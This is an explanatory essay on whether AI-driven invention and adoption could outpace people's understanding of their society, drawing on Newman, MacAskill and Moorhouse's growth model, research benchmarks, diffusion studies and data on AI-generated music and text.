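# Whether AI could change society faster than people can understand it

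## What it would mean for society to outrun people's understanding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do research and design work, and many of the people who build them expect this to speed up invention a great deal. Some forecasters speak of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If that happened, and if new technologies, products and styles went into ordinary use about as fast as they appeared, people might no longer understand the society they live in, including what the things around them do, who decides what, what to plan for, and what they can expect their neighbours to know. In 1970 the American writer Alvin Toffler was already calling the disorientation that comes from too much change in too short a time "future shock". AI gives a new reason to think the pace of change could rise much further while people keep learning at roughly the same speed.

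Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example from his own life in *Import AI 458* (2026). While he was on paternity leave from November 2025 to late February, Anthropic released a new language model, Opus 4.6. He tried the model during his leave and knew it was good, but he had not realised how much it had changed the way his colleagues worked. Some of them no longer wrote code at all, and spent their days giving work to the model and checking the results.

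A man who helped found the company and reads AI research papers as a hobby lost track of his own workplace in about three months. But he caught up quickly, and by 20 May he was explaining the change to an audience in Oxford. Someone without his advantages might have a harder time, especially if the hospital, the school and the bank were all changing at that rate and never slowed down long enough for people to catch up.

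### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a loss of understanding runs like this:

1. AI greatly raises the rate of invention.
2. Much of what AI helps to invent reaches daily life.
3. People, and the schools, news media and conversations through which they learn, do not speed up to match.
4. Nothing else makes up the difference.

Whether society outruns people's understanding depends on how fast it changes relative to how fast people learn. If society changed ten times as fast and people could also learn ten times as fast, they would keep up about as well as they do now. The argument depends on all four premises, and evidence could disprove any of them.

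Steve Newman, chairman and president of the nonprofit Golden Gate Institute for AI, defends a strong version of the first premise in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a Second Thoughts essay that takes 2025 as the present. He argues that past inventions could do only some jobs, so people whose work disappeared could retrain for something else. AI may become the first technology more adaptable than people, and it would then retrain faster than they can. He argues that AI, together with similarly versatile robots and better materials and manufacturing, would bring about what he calls the "Unrecognizable Age". He also expects that the speed at which people adapt will no longer limit the rate of change, because a company has to retrain its workers but can reassign an AI system on demand.

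Newman thinks predictions of massive change in the next few years are unrealistic, and says it could take up to 50 years, or "conceivably much, much less". Clark thinks AI may be able to develop its own successor within two years of his talk, and that if it does, what used to take ten years might take one. One reader of Newman's essay objected that world output since 1950, plotted on a logarithmic scale, looks like plain exponential growth, not the ever-steepening curve that Newman sees over two millennia. The clearest evidence against the first premise would be new drugs, materials and machines still arriving at the old pace after AI has taken over much of the research, because trials, experiments and factories take as long as they always did.

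Newman's scenario supports the second premise less than one might expect. To show how AI could get round the usual obstacles, he imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and doubling their number every year. After ten doublings there are about ten million. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots and as many digital minds, doing a million times as much research as humanity does. Because nobody lives or works on Ceres, permits and job losses don't slow this growth, but people on Earth also don't need to understand it to go about their daily lives. Clark likewise raises the possibility of a machine economy that "decouples" from the human one. Such an economy could change who holds power while leaving homes and offices much as they were, so the second premise might hold for politics but not for household life. If inventions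 piled up in laboratories and automated factories while homes and clinics changed at the familiar rate, that would count against the premise.

Anthropic is a sort of early trial of the third premise. According to Clark, the way people work there changes radically every three or four months, and some change roles several times a year. He describes a company producing far more than before, which is mild evidence that people can keep up. It is only mild because Anthropic picks its staff for exactly this work and now looks for young recruits who grew up with language models. People's sources of information may be a bigger problem than their ability to learn. In Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, Newman calls public writing about AI impossible to make sense of, and his frustration with it led him to found the institute. But frequent announcements about AI don't necessarily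 mean that people's lives are changing as fast. It would be better evidence against the premise if ordinary people in the fastest-changing places could still accurately describe how their workplace or bank operates.

The fourth premise looks the weakest, because the technology that speeds up change might also help people understand it. Clark gave an AI system ten years of his newsletter on AI research, had it draw graphs of AI progress, and then asked for twenty more. It read a few hundred papers and did in minutes what would have taken him weeks. Some of the graphs drew on papers and tests he had never seen, which he then read. However, he had spent years making such graphs by hand and knew which measurements were worthless, so he could judge the results better than most people could. He has begun to do the same with biology, where success would be stronger evidence that AI can help people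 keep up. The fourth premise would be seriously in doubt if people with no background in a subject used AI explanations and regularly came away with accurate beliefs about what had changed. It would also fail if new products became so simple that they needed little learning, or if societies chose to adopt them slowly.

### Three levels of understanding

Whether people understand their society depends on what counts as understanding. Practical understanding is knowing how to use something and what to expect of it. Causal understanding is knowing why it works and what would change if someone altered it. Orientation is broader. It means knowing roughly what kind of society one lives in, who decides what, and what to plan for.

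Most shoppers have a practical understanding of contactless bank cards. They know to tap the card on the reader, and what to try if that doesn't work. Few could explain that the chip computes a one-time code from a secret key, and that the bank checks the code before it approves the payment. An engineer who designs the chips has that causal understanding, but may never have wondered who can cut a person off from paying, who sees the record of purchases, or whether shops will still take cash in ten years. A pensioner who has never owned a card may have thought hard about those questions and put some banknotes in a drawer, and so have the orientation that the engineer lacks.

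Most people manage without a causal understanding of most of what they use. It becomes a problem when nobody has that understanding. The short story *turn left to eden* imagines a society in which automation has made everything seamless. One day the trains all run to the end of the line and crush together, and the ambulances stay parked at the hospital. Nobody understands why, and people clear the wreckage with human-driven trucks that have stood idle for a decade. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but it illustrates how practical understanding can be complete until the system fails.

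The claim is most serious for orientation, because people rely on it to vote, save and choose careers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which people gradually lose the ability to follow an economy run by AI, and so to steer it. People can also easily lose their orientation without noticing. Newman allows in his Second Thoughts essay that the new reality may "feel natural" to people who live through it day by day. That might mean they have adapted, but it might equally mean they have learned to use the new systems without understanding them.

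People's understanding of their society could get worse even if it has never been good. Brad Allenby's *You Want the Future?* calls it a "hubristic illusion" that people or their institutions can even perceive the present, let alone understand it. If he is right, citizens never saw their society whole, and nobody should measure the future against a past in which they did. A sceptic could conclude that there isn't much to lose. But people with a poor understanding of their own society can still usually act more successfully than people whose understanding fits a different one.

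### Shared reality and common knowledge

Beyond what each person knows, a society has a shared reality, which is the set of facts and interpretations that people hold in common and expect one another to hold. Those expectations matter as much as the beliefs themselves. Suppose two friends each hear that their usual café has closed and that the group now meets at another one. If neither knows that the other has heard, each may still go to the old café so that the other isn't left waiting there.

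Philosophers and game theorists call the missing ingredient common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement creates common knowledge without anyone having to work through that chain, because the listeners can all see each other listening.

Losing shared expectations is different from individual ignorance, and money shows why. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without knowing anything about central banking, because she expects her supplier to accept it from her, and the supplier expects the same of the next person. If she wants to know more, she can ask someone. But if people stop expecting one another to accept the note, it becomes worthless to her, and learning monetary economics won't restore its value.

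People could also understand the changes that affect them but have less knowledge in common. If everyone had an AI assistant that accurately explained whatever changes mattered to them, two neighbours could both be well informed about quite different things, and neither could assume that the other had heard of what they were talking about. Clark predicts that by November 2027 he will spend more time reading science fiction that AI writes specially for him than regular science fiction. This needn't worsen his understanding of the world, but it would make a colleague less likely to have read the same book.

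Rapid change matters here because common knowledge takes time to form. People have to learn a fact and then see others acting on it. They may not have time for both if a custom lasts six months rather than fifty years.

### Deception, unemployment and opaque machines

Three other worries about AI are often confused with this one. The most common is that AI will help people deceive each other, for example with fake videos. But people could lose track of how their society works even if every published statement were true, because there were too many to follow and they went out of date too quickly.

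Job loss is also a separate issue, since a worker can lose a job to a machine and fully understand what happened. Staff at Anthropic, by contrast, keep their jobs while their work keeps changing.

Another worry is that AI systems are themselves opaque. Clark describes AI as "more grown than made" and says that people do not fully understand it. But societies have lived before with technologies whose workings they could not explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it eases pain, and that gap did not stop people from understanding their society. Even if engineers could one day explain every step an AI system takes, people might still not understand how thousands of such systems were changing the world. Each of these worries could make a loss of understanding worse, but the loss could happen without any of them.

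### Katja Grace's post and the replies to it

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, works on big-picture questions about the future of AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she gave a practical reason for asking how fast AI will advance. If a fast "intelligence explosion" is likely, she said, people may have to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen after it.

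In a more personal post, *The other side of the tidal wave* (3 November 2023), she put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at maybe 10 to 20 per cent. She wrote that she felt more distress than that figure would suggest, because she found it hard to imagine life staying normal even if humanity survived. She listed things she expected superhuman AI to end or badly disrupt, including writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, learning, and easily telling what is conscious and what isn't. In the comments, she wrote that it felt like a warning sign if uncontrollable forces were going to replace everything in people's lives while they were busy trying to survive. She suspected that people would be much less calm about a smaller change close at hand, such as being forced to move to New York.

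Much of that list is about what makes life good, and a person can mourn a lost craft while understanding exactly what replaced it. But the item about consciousness is about understanding, because someone who can no longer tell which of the beings around them have feelings has stopped understanding something fairly basic about their world.

One commenter accused the post of status quo bias, which means preferring things as they are because they are familiar. The commenter wrote that the text would read much the same with "industrial revolution" in place of "AI", yet most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. This is a fair reply to the claim that the future will be bad, but a weaker one to the worry that change will outrun people's understanding, because industrialisation took generations and the people who prefer its results grew up with them. The same commenter granted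 that older people might fail to adapt, as some now struggle with the internet. Another pointed out that what matters is how much people lose by failing to adapt. Someone who ignores TikTok misses a little fun, but some older workers who ignored computers can no longer find a job.

A few commenters described feeling something like disorientation. One, in middle age, had spent much of their youth learning software that is now obsolete, and felt "adrift and rudderless". Another had mostly given up planning more than five years ahead. These people chose to join an online discussion about AI, so their remarks don't show how common the feeling is. The remarks also don't clearly show a loss of understanding, because if the future really is that uncertain, the person who stopped making long-term plans may understand the situation well.

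The most optimistic reply came from a chess player who enjoys the game more because computers have for years been far better at it than any human. The player can play against a person, then review the game with a chess program to find out what both of them missed. They expected superhuman AI to offer the same kind of tutoring in every intellectual field. It might, but the rules of chess don't change, so what the player learns from the program stays true. In a society that is changing quickly, what people learn from AI could go out of date.

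## How fast new technologies could be invented and adopted

How quickly people's knowledge goes out of date depends on how fast researchers invent new technologies and how soon those technologies come into ordinary use. AI could greatly speed up invention while adoption stays slow.

The most detailed argument for very fast invention is William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will more likely than not cause a "technology explosion", a sustained rise in the rate of technological progress large enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. That decade would start soon after AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. In early 2025 they expected AI to reach that point within twenty years, and perhaps within ten.

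### The idea production function

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation that growth economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is research effort, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalent, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

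The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. They set it at 2.4, so once technology is twice as good, the same number of researchers improve it at less than a fifth of the earlier rate. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assumed λ and estimated β from data for 1930 to 2015. Over roughly that period, the number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while technology kept improving at much the same rate.

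With these values, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year, roughly its average growth rate over the past century, improves technology by 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). Over a hundred years that makes technology about three and a half times as good. To improve that much in ten years, technology would have to improve by 12.5 per cent a year.

For progress to become ten times as fast straight away, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so research effort (S) has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. But progress at that speed also uses up the easier discoveries ten times as fast. To keep up the pace, research effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times its usual rate. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620 times (21.5 × 29). If effort builds up steadily instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse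 calculate that it has to double about once a year, which comes to about a thousandfold over the decade.

The number of human researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, so it increases by less than half in a decade. AI research effort can grow much faster, because companies can run more copies of a model as they buy more chips and make the model more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year.

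Their conservative case assumes much slower growth than that, in which power shortages stop companies from using more computing power to train models and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Each year, models still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run them doubles, so AI research effort grows by a factor of five a year, or about ten million over the decade. They calculate that technology would become around fifty times as good, which would otherwise take more than three hundred years. Even the square root of ten million, about 3,200, is well above the thousandfold increase they need.

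The margin is so large that the exact values of λ and β hardly matter. Whether the equation still holds at all matters more, because Bloom and his colleagues fitted it to a period in which research effort rose twentyfold, while MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to a ten-million-fold rise, nearly all of it in thinking rather than experiments.

### Experiments, equipment and waiting

Some research can't go faster however many researchers there are, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. MacAskill and Moorhouse deal with this in a note that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. A fast-growing population of AI researchers would first do all the work that can go on side by side. After that it would mostly be waiting. The note replaces the original equation with a logarithmic one:

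growth rate of A = θ · ln(S)

Here θ (theta) is another constant, and each tenfold rise in research effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. If technology now improves by 1.5 per cent a year, and small increases in effort help as much as they did in the first equation, that fixed amount is about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then brings growth to 19.6 per cent a year. This is only slightly above the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case "no longer seems clear". This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower the growth rate.

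The 19.6 per cent is also the rate at the end of the decade. If research effort grows steadily, progress takes more than seven years to reach ten times its normal speed, and the decade brings about seventy years' worth of progress. That would still be almost as hard to keep up with as a hundred years' worth.

Equipment is another limit. Researchers need laboratories, test plants and people to run them, which AI can't copy as it copies software. In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking (weighted 0.7) and everything physical (0.3), based on American figures that put labour at about 70 per cent of research spending. If the physical part doesn't grow, the initial jump has to be 3.73 times larger, about 80-fold, and thinking then has to grow by 57 per cent a year instead of 40. Together, these increase thinking around 7,000-fold over the decade. MacAskill and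 Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold. They compare this with a ten-billionfold increase in AI research. That doesn't match the ten-millionfold increase in their own conservative case, but even ten-millionfold is a thousand times more than they need.

This calculation wrongly assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. That may be roughly true when a clever analysis saves a laboratory half its experiments, but it is false for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years to see whether they relapse.

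MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could get far more out of each experiment. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful ones, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and they estimate that finding these by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. But they note that AlphaFold mostly predicts the final shape, while experiments can reveal other details that matter for making drugs. AlphaFold removed one very slow step, but clinical trials still take as long as before.

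More equipment would help too. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and use three quarters of their capacity to do so, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. If robots could do that, laboratories might multiply as well. However, the robots of 2025 were nowhere near able to do it, and the pair compared the robots' dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person.

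They also point out that overall progress is an average. Medicine and particle physics could stand still, and the world could still make a century's worth of progress in a decade through mathematics, computer science and computational biology. This makes their estimate more plausible but less useful for judging how confused people would be. A decade of extraordinary progress in mathematics would leave most people's workplaces and clinics much as they were. A field can also shrink as a share of the economy because it has become so productive. Farming was one of the largest employers in the United States in 1900, and it now makes up less than 1 per cent of the country's output.

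### What AI could do in research by late 2026

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the best AI systems could match experts on machine-learning problems only with time limits of up to about four hours. Later tests have measured how well AI chooses experiments, the skill that would help researchers get more results from scarce equipment.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coding system did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, reaching the same score with less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Its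 attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then, so the models now reach a good result much sooner. But the quality of their final results, however much of the 40 hours they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Efficiency is the more relevant measure for the limits on equipment. If AI made all the world's research equipment 2.3 times as productive, the rate of progress would rise by only about 20 per cent under MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, because equipment has a small weight in it. The gain would be much larger in a field where experiments are the main limit on progress.

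Jaffe and Sherburn's problems were easier than most science in one way, because a model could usually get a score within ten minutes. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 further experiments, but found no component without some precedent in the research literature. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because the human experts didn't invent anything on these problems either.

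Models also seem worse at choosing what to study than at studying it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Andy Hall and Andy Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TASTE* (Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton, 2026), models judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

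AI can speed up research while people still choose the questions. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot by METR, a group that tests AI systems, asked people to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in eight hours with Opus 4.6, the model that had changed Clark's workplace earlier in the year. The newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast on this one task.

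In November, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but that it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

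Outsiders can't easily learn more than this. Anthropic shared a lot of private information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster. But without them, the public can't check how fast one of the most important changes in the economy is happening.

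A rapid speed-up in AI research looks more likely than it did in early 2025. There is much less evidence of a similar speed-up in medicine or materials, where an experiment may take months and no program can score the result within minutes.

### Awake for one hour and forty minutes a day

To show what a century in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would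 probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

The difficulty comes from speeding up technology but not people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is a tenth of an ordinary waking day, so people would face ten times as much change for every hour they had to think about it.

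Institutional procedures can also slow the adoption of new technologies. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. If the world changed ten times as fast, a one-month delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

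But this second thought experiment leaves out that people who were awake for so little of the day would also have a tenth of the time to buy new machines, learn to use them and reorganise their offices around them. Many inventions would sit unused, and daily life would change more slowly than technology did. How hard it would be to keep up therefore depends on whether people have to do the work of adopting new technologies.

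### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technologies take time to change society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades".

Narayanan's World Bank slides on the same argument divide the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users then try these products, for example by making simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. AI companies control the speed of the first stage and have some influence over the second, but the last two depend on everyone else.

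In hospitals, for example, AI tools that predict which patients will develop conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use, according to Prospect magazine's account of Narayanan and Kapoor's research. Institutions can also keep old technology for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

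The same guide warns against treating access as use. Hundreds of millions of people could use ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, yet almost a year after their release fewer than 1 per cent of users did so on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. However, use of the thinking models rose sharply once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. Having to pick a model from a menu had been part of what held people back, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one update.

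In the past, new technologies have mostly taken a long time to affect the economy. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, electric dynamos took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics. A factory gained little by replacing its one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which required new buildings and new managers.

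Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) measured the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. The delay averaged 45 years, but that includes many poor countries, and it was shorter in the places where most inventions began. Newer technologies also spread faster than older ones, which suggests that AI won't take as long to spread as electricity did. However, people invented these technologies at the usual pace, so the trend doesn't show whether a country could adopt ten times as many at once.

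A delay between invention and adoption doesn't in itself slow change. Suppose every invention took 45 years to reach daily life, and researchers began to invent ten times as fast in 2030. Daily life would keep changing at its usual pace until 2075, and then start changing ten times as fast. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse think delays in research would postpone, but not prevent, a decade with a century's worth of progress.

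Adoption would make change more gradual if some inventions took much longer to adopt than others, or if organisations could handle only a few big changes at a time. If a century's worth of inventions arrived in one decade but came into use over forty years, people would see change at about two and a half times the usual rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that organisations do have such a limit. A hospital that has to retrain its nurses, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its insurers can't do all of that for ten new systems in the same year. It might skip nine of them and adopt the tenth, as many countries went straight to mobile phones without building a full landline network. Its staff would then have fewer but larger changes to learn.

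Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because they lie outside the technology. When asked what the world will look like in 2027, they said pretty much like 2025. They accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. In that case, Newman may be right that how fast people adapt would no longer set the limit, and the hospital wouldn't have to wait for its staff.

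### Ten million accounts in six weeks

Software can get through the early stages of adoption very quickly. On 8 September 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal AI agent, a program that does things for its user as well as answering questions. Six weeks later, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. People were also letting it spend their money. Mia Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reported that demand was so high that Meta's chief executive had to get the payments company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

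Not everyone who created a Muse account used it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Zuckerberg later said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it every day, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). If that share applies to 10 million accounts, Muse had around 2.5 million daily users, less than 1 per cent of the two countries' population.

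Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why such early figures can mislead. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but by their account it had only reached 200 million a year later. Threads, another Meta product, grew at least as fast at first and then turned out to be "something of a dud". Curious people will try almost anything that everyone is talking about. Six weeks is also too short for shops, banks or courts to change their rules in response to some customers now sending an agent.

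On the other hand, Muse requires less of its users than most new technologies have. They don't need to learn a new shopping website if the agent uses it for them, and the shop may not have to change anything. People who connect Muse to their email, calendar and bank account may soon depend on it for much of what they do each week. They would know how to use it without knowing how it had chosen between two sellers.

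Instant access can also make slow adoption feel fast. Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed this feeling to people's tendency to think that the change they are living through is the biggest yet, but later decided there was a better explanation. In the 1990s, someone might hear about the internet, find computers too expensive, try it at a friend's house and finally buy a connection years later. By then they knew roughly what they were getting. A new AI feature arrives on everyone's phone on the same day, and each person has to decide whether to use it while others warn them not to fall behind. Even if most people decide against it most of the time, they still have to keep thinking about it, so slow adoption protects them less than the usage figures suggest.

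### Technologies people can't refuse

How much new technology people have to learn about also depends on whether they can refuse it. People can choose not to watch AI-made films or buy a new kind of lamp, but an employee whose company moves all its work onto an AI system has to learn it or find another job. Even when a country adopts a technology slowly on average, some workers have to adapt quickly, as the staff at Anthropic did.

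In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of their working hours, according to figures Narayanan cites. At that level, most people were choosing when to use it. The share of hours would have to be much higher before AI determined how fast most people worked, and managers could bring that about by requiring its use.

Competition can have the same effect without anyone giving an order. If one side in a lawsuit uses AI to search a million documents, the other side's lawyers can hardly keep reading them by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor name legal services and scientific research as fields where AI sets off this kind of arms race. They think much of the extra work brings no benefit to society. But lawyers still have to learn the tools, so a technology may spread quickly even where it is little use overall.

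Competition between countries might be harder still to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if robots could build factories quickly, any country that waived its planning rules would soon have most of the world's industry. Others would then feel strong economic and military pressure to follow. This is a serious problem for the view that laws and institutions will keep change slow, because governments can alter the laws. But countries have put up with slow planning systems for decades despite the great harm to themselves, so the argument isn't decisive. They might be less patient if a rival's industry were doubling every two or three years.

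Governments can also leave people with no alternative to adopting a new technology. When American television stations switched off their main analogue broadcasts in June 2009, anyone who relied on an old set and an aerial had to get a converter or a new television. Viewers had years of warning, and the new equipment worked much like the old. A tax office or benefits agency that moved to AI agents at short notice would demand far more of people, especially those who had never used one. But governments can also slow adoption. American doctors can't simply hand their decisions over to a chatbot, because regulators control medical devices and patients can sue for malpractice.

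Some technologies change many people's lives even though few people use them. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. No household had to learn how to operate it, but within days people everywhere knew that a single aircraft could destroy a city, and they had to rethink what a war would mean and what their governments might do. An AI system used only by armies or central banks could have a similar effect, and it would barely show up in any count of users.

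## Whether more products and styles mean more novelty

If AI is going to overwhelm people with new things, it should happen first in music, writing, games and clothes, because anyone can play a new song or order a new shirt within seconds, while a hospital may take years to adopt a new machine. The number of new items has certainly gone up. It is much less clear that people come across more things that are new to them, or that the new items take any effort to understand.

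### 90,000 songs a day

The French music service Deezer uses software to detect the traces, mostly inaudible, that AI music generators leave in a recording. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all the tracks it receives on peak days. Those tracks get only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because someone used programs to play the tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. If that still holds, real listening to AI music could be under half a per cent of the total. Apple Music, which built its own detector, has similar figures. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, one of the service's executives said in April that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-made and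 that they get less than 0.5 per cent of listening.

Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has some interest in making the number of AI uploads look large. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason so few people hear them. The low share of listening is therefore partly a result of company policy, and another service could choose differently.

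But much music is barely heard, whoever makes it. Luminate, which collects data for the music charts, counted 106,000 new tracks a day in 2025 (*2025 Year-End Music Report*, 2026). Of the 253 million tracks it followed, 120.5 million had ten streams or fewer that year, while about 541,000, roughly one in 470, accounted for nearly half of all streaming. If uploads doubled, most of the extra tracks would probably get few plays or none.

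Written text is harder to count, since many pages mix human and AI writing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of two AI detectors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI writing in only 10 per cent of a July sample of English-language pages from the same archive. They used one of the same detectors but did not make that correction. The share was much higher among newer pages, at 35 per cent of those published since ChatGPT came out.

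The marketing firm Graphite studied only articles, running 55,400 of them through three AI detectors (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new articles were written mainly by AI by early 2025, and that the share has hardly changed since.

None of these counts measures how much more text there is. If a roofing firm used to write its own web page and now has AI do it, the AI share goes up while the number of pages stays the same. AI text is also less common where people are likely to look. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 per cent of pages on the web's best-connected sites, compared with 27.5 per cent on the least connected. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles that rank in Google Search.

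Games and clothes show that companies can release huge numbers of products without generative AI. More than 19,000 games came out on the online shop Steam in 2025, according to the tracking site SteamDB, and nearly half of them had fewer than ten reviews late in the year. Sheng Lu, who studies the clothing trade at the University of Delaware, counted about 1.3 million new items on the fast-fashion site Shein over twelve months in the early 2020s, when Zara listed about 35,000. Shein typically makes only 100 or 200 of an item at first and orders more if it sells. It is therefore testing a huge number of designs on its customers, but each customer sees only a tiny share of them, and they are kinds of clothing people already know how to wear.

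### Two metaphors for time

A large number of items can still contain little variety. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, is the best-known early experiment on this. They asked 293 people to write a very short story. Some had no help, some could get one idea from the language model GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1 per cent more novel than the unaided ones. But a computer comparison of the stories' content found that stories in the one-idea group were 10.7 per cent more similar to one another than the unaided stories were.

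Those writers all got their ideas from the same model, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competition between AI companies may not restore the variety. When Jiang's team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver. Across a hundred open-ended requests of this kind, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, depending on the pair of models. These requests were short and lacked detail, however, and a songwriter who tells a model about her own divorce will probably get a song less like other people's.

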